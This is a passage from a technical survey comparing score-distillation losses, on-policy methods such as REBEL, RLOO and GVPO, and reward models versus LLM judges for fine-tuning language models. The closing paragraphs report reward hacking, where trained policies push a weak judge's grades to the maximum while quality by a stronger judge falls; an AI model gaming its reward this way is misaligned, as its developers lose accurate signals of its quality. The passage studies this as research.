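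The binary labels for the "Both" column came from HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, so those runs had more data as well as a second kind of feedback. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the settings are therefore not directly comparable. The extra data raised the average for Mistral and Qwen but slightly lowered it for Llama and Gemma. Qwen's average rose even though its general knowledge score fell from 48.9 to 44.8, while its mathematics score rose from 34.6 to 42.6.

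#### The online comparison with PPO

Wang and colleagues also compared online squared error with PPO. A 3-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to HelpSteer2 prompts, and both methods used the same learning rate. The results were:

| Starting model | Measure | Untrained | PPO | Online MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | Average of seven benchmarks | 39.4 | 39.2 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | AlpacaEval | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
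| Mistral 7B | Average of seven benchmarks | 46.6 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval | 10.3% | 10.2% | 10.5% |

Squared error did better than PPO in every row, but neither method changed the models much. PPO made both models slightly worse, so it was a weak baseline. The largest difference between the methods on AlpacaEval was one percentage point.

The strong penalties help explain why so little happened. Squared error used $\beta = 30$ and PPO used $\beta = 10$. If two responses differ by 3 points on the reward model's scale, the optimal policy at $\beta = 30$ multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by $e^{0.1}$, an increase of about 11 per cent. At $\beta = 10$ the increase is 35 per cent. Such penalties keep a policy close to its starting point unless the scores are very spread out.

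On eight A100 processors, 20,000 steps took 6.5 hours with squared error and 8 hours with PPO, a reduction of 19 per cent. Squared error also needs less memory because it has no value model. Online cross-entropy would have the same advantage, so the saving comes from replacing PPO and doesn't help in choosing between the two distillation losses.

### Comparisons from 2026

Two studies from early 2026 trained with both kinds of loss on the same data. Neither study tuned the two losses equally thoroughly, and neither found that one loss performed consistently better.

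#### Ratings on a fixed dataset

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback's ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. GPT-4 had rated the training data, so the evaluator was a different model.

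RPO with the Bernoulli KL distance did best for Llama on AlpacaEval, but less well in the other five combinations of model and benchmark. Fisch and colleagues' form of squared error was not the best in any of the six. Two new methods, described below, usually did better than both.

Squared error produced good results only after the researchers cut its learning rate to $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the rate for most other methods. *UNA* made the opposite adjustment, giving squared error the higher rate. In *UNA* a sigmoid keeps the loss's slope small, whereas here the slope grows with the score difference. UltraFeedback's overall ratings can differ by several points, and if they enter the loss on their original scale, a difference of 4 at $\beta = 0.1$ requires the log-odds to shift by 40. A learning rate chosen for one form of squared error may therefore not suit another.

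Viano and colleagues also call RPO difficult to tune and blame a loss function that is not smooth. The Bernoulli KL divergence is smooth in either direction, but its direction matters. Their formula puts the policy's win probability first, while Sun and colleagues put the target first. Reversing the order changes the slope to

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(m) \,\|\, \sigma(d)\big) = \sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)(m-d).$$

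At $m = 0$, this slope is exactly a quarter of the squared-error slope, so a difference of 8 again gives a slope 13 times as large as a difference of 0.6. When $m$ is large, the slope is close to zero. If the target is 0.6 and the policy has overshot to 6, the slope is only 0.013, compared with 0.352 for soft-label BCE. Large differences can therefore push the policy off target early, and the loss then barely corrects it. If the code follows the printed formula, the experiment did not test soft-label BCE, and the reversed order may be why RPO was hard to tune.

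One of the new methods, ML-RDPO, adds the two kinds of loss together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log \sigma(m) + \frac{(d-m)^2}{2V}.$$

Maximum likelihood gives squared error if a score difference equals the true difference plus Gaussian noise with variance $V$, and it gives DPO's log loss if annotators choose winners at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Training can use the sum of the two losses when the data has both scores and labels, and the log loss alone for pairs without scores. In one test, ML-RDPO beat DPO even when only half of the training pairs had scores.

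The same analysis explains why labels alone can be inefficient for learning large differences. With a true difference of 8, the weaker response wins about once in 3,000 comparisons. Distinguishing a difference of 8 from one of 10 would therefore take thousands of labels for the same pair, whereas one accurate score difference would be enough. In the paper's bounds, the amount of data DPO needs grows exponentially with the range of rewards. For squared error on scores, it grows only with the square of that range plus the noise variance.

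It is less clear that adding the DPO term caused ML-RDPO's better results. The researchers chose $V = 0.01$ after trying five values, and at that value the squared-error term dominates. For a score difference of 0.6, the combined loss is lowest at $m = 0.604$, almost the same target as with squared error alone. The learning rate and other settings may explain more of the difference in results than the information in the labels does.

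The other new method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating difference from $m$ inside DPO's sigmoid. It performed best in three of the six combinations. Because it still uses a hard label, its loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so it does not match the scores the way distillation does.

The ranking also changed with model size. On small models from the SmolLM2 family, RPO was among the best methods at 135 million parameters and roughly level with RDPO at 360 million, but RDPO was clearly ahead at 1.7 billion. Viano and colleagues retuned the methods for these models because the best settings had changed substantially.

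#### Fresh responses with a shared setup

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) kept more of the setup constant. All its chat runs started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, used UltraFeedback prompts and the ArmoRM reward model, and had the same batch size and peak learning rate. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to every prompt.

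The experiments compared soft-label BCE, DPO and two versions of squared error. One version is based on REBEL, which computes implicit rewards relative to the previous round's policy. Repeated rounds therefore have the same effect as steadily lowering $\beta$, and the policy eventually gives only the highest-scoring response. The other version, which is calibrated, slows this drift by subtracting part of the implicit reward that the policy has already learnt. BCE and DPO always computed implicit rewards relative to the original model.

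The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, where the starting model scored 32.0 per cent, were:

| Training | DPO | Soft-label BCE | REBEL | Calibrated squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses from the starting model | 41.3% | 36.5% | 33.9% | – |
| Fresh responses, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.9% | 40.8% | 39.0% |
| Fresh responses, round 3 | 45.4% | 44.0% | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Fresh responses, round 5 | – | – | 42.9% | 44.1% |

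After three rounds, soft-label BCE and REBEL were only 0.2 points apart with the length adjustment. Without it, BCE led by 44.1 to 42.4 per cent. REBEL declined after the third round, while the calibrated version continued to improve. Since both use squared error, that difference is explained by the choice of reference, not the shape of the loss. In Matrenok and colleagues' experiments, QRPO and REBEL also produced different results even though both use squared error.

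The penalties again differed widely. For BCE, Kim and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 and multiplied the score differences by 100, which gives an effective penalty of 0.0005. REBEL's penalty was 0.000001 in the first round, 0.0001 in the second and 0.01 from the third onwards. In the first round, REBEL's target policy was therefore much further from its reference than BCE's was, which may explain REBEL's early lead.

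On fixed responses, BCE did better than squared error, as in the NVIDIA experiment, but the BCE run lasted three epochs and the squared-error run five. DPO beat both by a wide margin, even though it used only labels derived from the same reward model's scores. Distillation should have an advantage when the sizes of the score differences are informative and the policy can fit them. With only two responses per prompt from the same model, many differences may have been too small or too noisy to help.

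## Training on a fixed dataset or on fresh samples

With a fixed dataset, all the scoring happens before training and can run in parallel. Every later run can reuse the scores, so a search over 50 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ needs no more scoring than a single run. Training on fresh samples requires generating and scoring new responses in every run. It also rules out most human grading, because people can't grade responses as fast as the training loop generates them.

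With a fixed dataset, the loss depends only on the responses in that dataset, so a policy can match every score and still write bad answers. The theorem for the pairwise loss rules this out only if the data include every possible response.

### Coverage

Suppose that one response makes up 1 in 1,000 of the training data but 1 in 10 of the optimal policy's answers. A squared error of 4 on that response adds only 0.004 to the average training loss. Averaged over the optimal policy's answers, the same mistake adds 0.4. *Coverage* describes how well the data represent the responses that a good policy would write. A simple measure is the largest ratio between the two probabilities:

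$$C_{\mu \to \pi} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the data and $\pi$ is the policy of interest. A lower value is better. In this example $C$ is at least 100, and it is infinite if $\pi$ can write something that $\mu$ never does.

Samples from the reference policy cover the optimal policy less well as $\beta$ decreases, because the optimal policy moves further from the reference. In the running example, the optimal policy raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.769, so $C$ is 1.54. With many possible responses and scores between 0 and 1, $C$ can be as high as $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

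### REBEL

*REBEL* (2024) addresses this by collecting new data as the policy changes. Each round has four steps:

1. For each prompt, sample one response $y$ from the current policy $\pi_t$ and another, $y'$, from a base distribution $\mu$. The base can be $\pi_t$ itself or a fixed dataset.
2. Score both responses.
3. Fit a new policy to the score difference with the pairwise squared error, using $\pi_t$ as the reference:

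$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right)^2\right].$$

4. Make $\pi_{t+1}$ the current policy and start again.

If every fit were perfect, the probability of B in the running example would be 0.769 after one round, 0.917 after two and 0.973 after three. The log-odds grow by 1.2 each round because the scores are applied again to the previous round's policy.

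Real fits are not perfect, and the paper's main theorem allows for this. Assume that in every round the average squared error on the sampled pairs is at most $\varepsilon$. After $T$ rounds with a suitable $\beta$, at least one of the policies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + \sqrt{C_{\mu \to \pi^*}\, \varepsilon}\right)$$

for any comparison policy $\pi^*$. The first term shrinks with more rounds. The second combines the fitting error with coverage. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 costs about 0.12 points of average score when $C = 1.54$, but a full point when $C = 100$, which makes the bound useless for scores between 0 and 1.

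This guarantee matched the strongest of its kind for policy optimisation in 2024. It requires accuracy only on average over the sampled pairs, which is a much weaker condition than accuracy on every possible response. At least one response in each pair must come from the current policy, or the bound gains another factor for how well the data cover that policy. The theorem does not identify which of the $T$ policies is the good one, and it measures success by the scorer's own scores, even on kinds of response where the scorer fails.

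The main experiment used TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 compared summaries from Pythia models of three sizes with summaries written by people:

| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9% | 28.2% | 45.2% |
| DPO, fixed human preferences | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| DPO, fresh pairs labelled by the reward model | 47.2% | 63.1% | – |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| RLOO, two samples per prompt | – | – | 74.2% |
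| RLOO, four samples per prompt | – | – | 77.9% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

At the two smaller sizes, REBEL beat DPO trained on fresh pairs by 7 to 8 points. This DPO used the same training loop and reward model but learned only from which response scored higher, so the result is good evidence that the sizes of the score differences helped. REBEL's lead over PPO was about 3 points, which is modest for a test on 600 summaries, and REBEL also moved slightly further from the starting model. At 6.9 billion parameters, the best three methods were level, and the PPO and RLOO results at that size come from other papers.

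The 2.8B models also show that training on fixed data can produce a high reward-model score without better summaries. The DPO model trained on fixed preferences scored slightly higher than the PPO model (2.40 against 2.37), but its KL divergence from the starting model was more than twice as large, and its summaries' win rate was 14 percentage points lower.

More rounds of REBEL did not always help. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B, the researchers sampled five responses to every prompt in UltraFeedback and trained on the best and worst. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 48.3 per cent after one round, 50.0 after two and 49.7 after three, while the score on Arena-Hard fell from 34.5 to 30.0. The researchers suspect overfitting to the prompts. DPO trained on the first round's data had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.9 per cent on AlpacaEval, but its unadjusted win rate was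 nearly the same as that of REBEL's first round (41.6 against 41.8 per cent).

### How fresh samples improve coverage

REBEL's theorem treats coverage as a fixed number. Kim and colleagues (2026) analyze how coverage changes during on-policy training. The first batch comes from a policy that rarely produces the best responses, so it gives only a rough estimate of the target. If the batch is large enough, the new policy is still closer to the target than the old one. Its samples then cover the target better, so the next batch of the same size is more informative.

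They first work this out for preference labels and a simple class of policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features. In the worst case, any method restricted to pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples to reduce the error in the policy's parameters to $\varepsilon$. On-policy DPO needs on the order of the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, on-policy DPO needs about 39,000 samples, compared with a million for the restricted methods. Here $C$ compares how much the features vary under each policy, and it can be much smaller than the largest probability ratio.

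For score distillation they use a broader class of policies and another measure of coverage. Write a policy as $\pi_f \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(f)$, so that $f$ is the implicit reward divided by $\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt. The *mean absolute deviation* of a function $f$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MAD}_\pi(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\,\big|f(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi} f(x,y')\big|\,\right].$$

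Subtracting the average removes the per-prompt constant. If $f^*$ belongs to the optimal policy, then $\mathrm{MAD}_{\pi^*}(f - f^*)$ measures the policy's error on the responses the optimal policy would generate. This error is 0.43 for the untrained policy in the running example. Coverage is now the smallest $C$ for which an error's deviation under the optimal policy is at most $C$ times its deviation under the policy that generated the samples.

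The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The class of policies contains both the true optimal policy and the policy that is optimal under the reward model.
- Coverage is good near the target. More exactly, the worst value of $C$ at distance $r$ from the target has a convex upper bound that is a moderate constant at $r = 0$.
- Each batch is large enough for the starting policy's coverage, so its size $n$ grows in proportion to $C$.

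After $K$ rounds, with high probability, the error is then at most the largest of three terms:

$$\mathrm{MAD}_{\pi^*}(\hat f_K - f^*) \le \max\left(\frac{R\,d}{\eta\, n} \log \frac{K n}{\delta},\;\; R\,\eta^K,\;\; \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\right).$$

Here $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $\eta$ is any number we choose between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 0.5$, the second term halves with every round, so ten rounds reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. The first term falls as $1/n$, so a tenfold reduction takes roughly ten times as many samples. For on-policy DPO, the corresponding error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the same reduction takes roughly a hundred times as many samples.

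The rate is faster because a reward model gives the exact score difference every time, without the noise of a randomly drawn preference label. This argument doesn't apply to a judge whose grades vary between calls, and the rate is slower again if no policy in the class can match the reward model. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer squared error to cross-entropy, since the two have the same optimum when a policy can fit every pair.

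The third term, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, is the reward model's own error, which more samples and more rounds do not reduce. The theorem still requires a larger first batch when the starting policy has poor coverage, and $C$ can be as large as $e^{2R}$. In the linear setting with exact scores, ordinary regression can recover the target from one sufficiently large fixed dataset, so fresh sampling is unnecessary.

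The experiments support the general prediction but don't test the rate, since they don't vary the batch size or measure the distance to the optimal policy. In the chat experiments described earlier, DPO, soft-label cross-entropy and REBEL all ended up better when trained on several rounds of fresh responses than on a fixed set. On TL;DR, Kim and colleagues trained DPO either for five rounds on fresh summaries or for five passes over the first round's summaries. Across five runs of each version, the policy trained on fresh summaries improved significantly, while the other levelled off early and then got worse.

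### Why the gradient is the same as RLOO's

When every update uses fresh samples, squared-error distillation is hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, samples a response and changes its log-probability in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the updates less noisy. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $K$ responses to one prompt and uses the average reward of the other $K-1$ as each response's baseline.

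Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, compares RLOO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which includes each response in its own baseline, and finds the difference modest in practice. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) shows that subtracting the average of the other responses gives the same estimate as subtracting the full average, apart from a factor of $K/(K-1)$.

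To include the KL penalty, RLOO can subtract it from the reward, as in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025). For response $y_k$, the penalised reward is

$$s_k = r(x,y_k) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)} = r(x,y_k) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_k).$$

This is the explicit reward minus the implicit reward, which is also the error that score distillation tries to make equal for all responses. Let $\tilde s_k = s_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne k} s_j$. RLOO then moves the policy in the direction

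$$g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde s_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x).$$

Now take the squared-error loss with the same leave-one-out baseline, $\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k \tilde s_k^2$. For $K = 2$ it is the pairwise distillation loss. Its gradient follows in three steps:

1. Since $\tilde s_k = \frac{K}{K-1}(s_k - \bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average over all $K$ responses, the loss equals $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{K}{K-1}\right)^2 \sum_k (s_k - \bar s)^2$.
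2. Differentiating gives $\left(\frac{K}{K-1}\right)^2 \sum_k (s_k - \bar s)\, \nabla_\theta s_k$. The gradient of $\bar s$ drops out because the deviations $s_k - \bar s$ sum to zero.
3. The score does not depend on the policy, so $\nabla_\theta s_k = -\beta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \frac{K}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde s_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x) = -\frac{\beta K^2}{K-1}\, g.$$

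Training moves against the gradient of a loss, so both methods push the policy in the same direction. The factor depends only on $\beta$ and $K$, and the learning rate can absorb it.

In the running example, suppose the untrained policy generates A once and B once. RLOO's direction is $0.3\,(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(B) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(A))$. The gradient of the squared error is $-0.6$ times the same difference, or $-2$ times RLOO's direction, which matches the formula's ratio of $-0.5 \times 4 = -2$.

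Sun and colleagues derived this equivalence for language models, but the underlying result is older. In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) proved that, on a model's own samples, half the variance of the log-ratio between the model and its target distribution has the same gradient as the KL divergence from the model to the target. For a policy, the target is $\pi^*$, and minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the KL-regularised objective.

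They add that the code must treat the samples as fixed when it computes the gradient. If it also differentiates through how the policy chose them, the two gradients differ.

Score distillation avoids reinforcement learning when it trains on a fixed dataset, but not when it trains on fresh samples. With new samples at every step, squared-error distillation is a policy-gradient method that needs as much sampling as other such methods and is just as noisy. It avoids PPO's value model and PPO's limits on how much each update can change the policy, but so does RLOO. Cross-entropy on fresh samples also gives a policy gradient of this general form, but with different weights, so it is not RLOO.

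REBEL's first gradient step in each round matches RLOO's with two samples, but any further steps on the same batch no longer do, because the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. Ordinary policy gradients then need a correction, usually the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, which can become very large. Squared error doesn't need this correction because its optimum doesn't depend on where the samples came from, as long as they cover enough of the possible responses.

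### Centring a group of responses

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, use this property to train on groups of responses from mixed sources. Their method, group variance policy optimisation, subtracts the group average from both kinds of reward before comparing them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GVPO}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[\big(r_k - \bar r\big) - \big(\hat r_k - \bar{\hat r}\big)\Big]^2.$$

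As with pairs, the subtraction removes $\beta \log Z(x)$. Up to a constant, this loss equals the pairwise loss summed over every pair in the group, so five sampled responses provide ten comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues prove that only the optimal policy minimises the loss if the sampling distribution gives nonzero probability to every response the reference policy can produce. They call this condition mild, because a language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero. But the theorem applies to the loss averaged over infinitely many samples. With five responses per prompt, most possible responses never appear, so poor coverage is as much of a problem as before.

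Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GVPO on competition mathematics with correctness as the score, averaged 52.0 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 46.7 when trained with GRPO and 35.0 before training. In a test with ten random seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GVPO led on all five benchmarks, but by only 1.2 points on average, and the standard deviations between runs were about 1 to 2 points. Replacing some fresh responses with old ones did little harm to the smaller model's performance, which would reduce the amount of new sampling needed.

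Another experiment removed parts of the loss. Expanding the square produces a reward term, the variance of the policy's log-probabilities, and their covariance with the reference's. Removing either the variance or the covariance made the model write incoherent text and score zero on every benchmark. This is because the loss has no minimum without the variance, while removing the covariance also removes the reference, so training treats every string of tokens as equally plausible to begin with.

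*GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a student that copies a teacher. The score is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the reference's, and $\beta$ is 1, so the optimal policy is the teacher. The loss uses only the probability of a whole response, so the two models can use different tokenizers. With one 8-billion-parameter teacher, a small student trained this way averaged 36.0 per cent on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.8 per cent for one trained with an ordinary policy gradient. Squared error probably doesn't explain this gap, because the student trained on fresh samples, where the two gradients should agree. GVPO also reduced the weight of long responses, and it generally did worse when that reduction was small or absent.

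Centring also works outside language models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion model that generates images by gradually removing noise. They centre with a weighted average whose weights sum to one and can favour high-scoring images. Equal weights give GVPO's loss, and equal weights with two samples give the pairwise loss. The exact probability of an image is too hard to compute, so they estimate the implicit reward from how much better the new model removes noise than the reference does.

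The reference moves during training, as in REBEL, so much of the work went into controlling drift. The method updates the reference slowly, uses a separate model to generate samples, and penalizes moving away from the original model. When the reference followed the policy too quickly, the model trained to render text produced plain words on flat backgrounds, which scored well but left out the rest of what the prompt described.

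With all the controls, the share of text rendered correctly rose from 0.59 to 0.92, and a measure of human preference stayed at 0.87. A competing method, DiffusionNFT, rendered 0.97 of the text correctly, but its preference score fell to −0.81. With a KL penalty, the policy-gradient method Flow-GRPO also reached 0.92 and had a preference score of 0.95, so staying close to the original model may matter more here than using squared error.

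## Distilling from a reward model or from a judge

The distillation losses can use scores from a reward model or a judge. The two differ in cost and in the mistakes a policy copies from them.

### Cost per score

A reward model processes the prompt and response once and outputs a number. A judge also has to process grading instructions, but it needs only slightly more compute if software takes its grade from the probabilities of its first output token. Judges need much more compute when they write out their reasoning.

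Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to judge responses with three amounts of reasoning. They measured its agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger judge that they treated as the gold standard:

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the gold-standard judge |
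|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

If a prompt and response together have 500 tokens, a reward model the same size as the high-effort judge processes 500 tokens, while the judge processes about 1,480 because it also generates 982, so it needs about three times as much arithmetic. The difference in waiting time is larger, because a model can process the 500 input tokens in parallel but has to generate the other 982 one after another.

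When Liu and colleagues used reasoning judges to train policies on fresh responses, 32 A100 GPUs ran the judge and another 32 trained the policy. A full run took about 120 hours, so judging used about 3,840 GPU-hours.

For eight responses to a prompt, a pointwise judge makes 8 calls, while a pairwise judge makes 28 to compare every pair. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long. In score distillation, subtracting the eight pointwise scores from one another gives all 28 differences, so pairwise judging is worth the extra compute only if it is much more accurate.

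### Training data and changes of criteria

A developer can prompt an existing model to judge responses without collecting any training data, and this works well for some tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) gave judges one correct and one incorrect solution to the same mathematics problem. Without any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored the correct solution higher 88 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 93 per cent on SVAMP, two sets of school-level problems. On harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3.5-9B reached 94.9 per cent.

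General chat quality is harder to define. Liu and colleagues found that when Qwen3-14B judged without reasoning, its agreement with the gold-standard judge was only 41.7. Giving it a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold-standard judge, raised agreement to 60.9. Fine-tuning it on about 164,000 scored responses raised agreement to 87.8 without a rubric. Some of the initial disagreement may come from the two models using the 0-to-9 scale differently, which matters more for distillation than for ranking.

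Reward models need training data, often a lot of it. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists reward models trained on between 70,000 and 40 million examples. *GRAM* (2025) reduces the need for labels by training a generative reward model on a large amount of unlabelled data first, then on labelled data. Developers can then apply the model directly or adapt it to a new task. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a 3-billion-parameter version of GRAM scored 83.6 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 82.4 per cent for GPT-4o acting as a judge.

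A developer can change a judge's criteria by editing its prompt, but changing a reward model's criteria usually requires new labels and more training. Fine-tuning can also tie a judge to one set of criteria. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by including a written rubric in the training examples, so that the criteria remain an input that a user can change. Its 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels on 76.8 per cent of the PandaLM test set, compared with 69.6 per cent before training. This result does not measure how well the judge adapts when someone rewrites the rubric.

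Whether the scores come from a reward model or a judge, a developer who changes the criteria has to rescore every response in the fixed dataset and retrain the policy.

### Resolution and calibration

*IdeaReward* found that judges that write whole-number grades tie far more often than reward models do. Reading the judges' token probabilities instead removes most of these ties. In Shen and colleagues' test on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B ranked 88.0 per cent of pairs correctly using the probability of "yes", but only 74.5 per cent using a rubric-based grade from 1 to 10. They counted a pair as correct only if the better solution scored strictly higher, so ties probably explain part of the gap. Whole-number grades did nearly as well on AIME problems, where the same judge ranked 89.7 per cent of pairs correctly with them and 91.0 per cent with the probability of "yes".

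These figures measure ranking, which is a weak test of calibration. A judge that gave every correct solution 0.99 and every incorrect one 0.98 would rank all the pairs correctly, but at $\beta = 0.5$ its scores would barely change the policy. A reward model's score gaps can also be too small, and long training on single comparisons can make them too large.

### Length, position, style and own outputs

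*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists four biases that earlier studies found in judges. Judges can favour long responses, particular styles, their own outputs, and whichever response comes first or last. Position bias affects only judges that are given two responses in one prompt, because a reward model or pointwise judge scores each response separately.

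The other three biases can affect both reward models and judges. A reward model does not write responses, but if it is trained on a judge's labels, it can inherit the judge's preference for the judge's own writing.

In score distillation, a bias matters only if it changes the gap between responses to the same prompt. Suppose response A in the running example is longer and the judge adds 0.2 to its score for length. The scores become 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, and the optimal probability of B falls from 0.769 to 0.690.

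Training a reward model on a judge's labels can make a bias worse. RM-Bench tests whether a scorer prefers the better response when style varies. In its easy cases the better response also has the more elaborate style, and in its hard cases the worse one does. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on GPT-4o's choices between pairs of responses, with these results:

| Scorer | Easy cases | Hard cases |
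|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.8% | 48.2% |
| Reward model trained on its choices | 91.9% | 13.6% |

The reward model was better than its teacher when style pointed to the right answer and much worse when it didn't, which suggests that it had learned to use style as a shortcut. The pattern was the same with Qwen3-14B as the teacher. On hard cases, where guessing would give 50 per cent, Qwen3-14B scored 52.1 per cent and its reward model scored 19.8 per cent.

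Developers can also train judges to ignore such features. Yang and colleagues changed the order, length or format of responses while keeping their meaning, then used DPO to train the judge to prefer judgements that stayed the same. Skipping this stage lowered the judge's agreement with human labels on PandaLM only from 76.8 to 75.7 per cent. This agreement is an indirect measure of bias, since people may also favour longer or better-formatted answers.

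### Ageing

A scorer learns from the responses that existed when developers trained it. Singh and colleagues tested how judges perform when the models they grade improve. They divided nine models into a weaker group, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of hard mathematics problems in a set, and a stronger group, which solved 42 to 50 per cent. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect response from the same model.

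The table shows results for judges trained with DPO. Accuracy takes account of whether a judge's choice depends on the order of the responses.

| Judge | Change in accuracy from weaker to stronger responses | Gain from training on stronger responses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6 points | 4.3 points |
| Mistral 24B | −3.2 points | 4.4 points |

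Across all three training methods, judges trained on weaker responses scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on stronger responses than on weaker ones. Training on stronger responses recovered 0.3 to 7.6 points. The DPO judges trained on stronger responses scored 1.2 to 2.7 points higher on them than the judges trained on weaker responses did on weaker ones, so stronger responses were not simply harder to judge.

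The groups separate the models more reliably by ability than by age. Ministral 8B is in the weaker group, but it came out in October 2024, a month after two of the models in the stronger group.

Updating a judge reduces its accuracy on older responses only slightly, if at all. On weaker responses, judges trained on stronger responses scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old judges. Continuing to train an old judge on new responses also worked, though on stronger responses, training from scratch was 3.3 points better for Llama and less than a point better for the other two.

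Judges can lose more accuracy on new questions than on responses from new models. On questions absent from their training data, judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate than on new responses to familiar questions. A judge fine-tuned on one set of prompts may therefore give less accurate scores on the prompts a developer wants to use for distillation.

When a policy trains on fresh samples, its responses change during training, so a scorer can become outdated before the run ends. Reward models have this problem too, as the overoptimisation in Sun and colleagues' experiments showed. A prompted judge has no fine-tuning data to go out of date, and a developer can replace it with a newer model. But the new model may space its grades differently, so $\beta$ may need to be retuned.

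### What policies learn from reasoning judges

Most comparisons of judges stop at static tests, but Liu and colleagues trained policies against different judges. In their experiment, gpt-oss-120b graded responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce its grades. Judges without reasoning trained on the grades alone. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and grades, then trained with reinforcement learning on a reward that fell as the squared error of their grade rose.

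The researchers then used each judge to train three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) with GRPO. The reward was the judge's mean grade, usually with no KL penalty. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b graded each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. As in Sun and colleagues' comparison of the losses, one model produced both the original grades and the evaluation grades.

When the training judge did not reason, the policies' scores from that judge rose, usually to the maximum of 9. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell, a clear case of overoptimisation, or reward hacking. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

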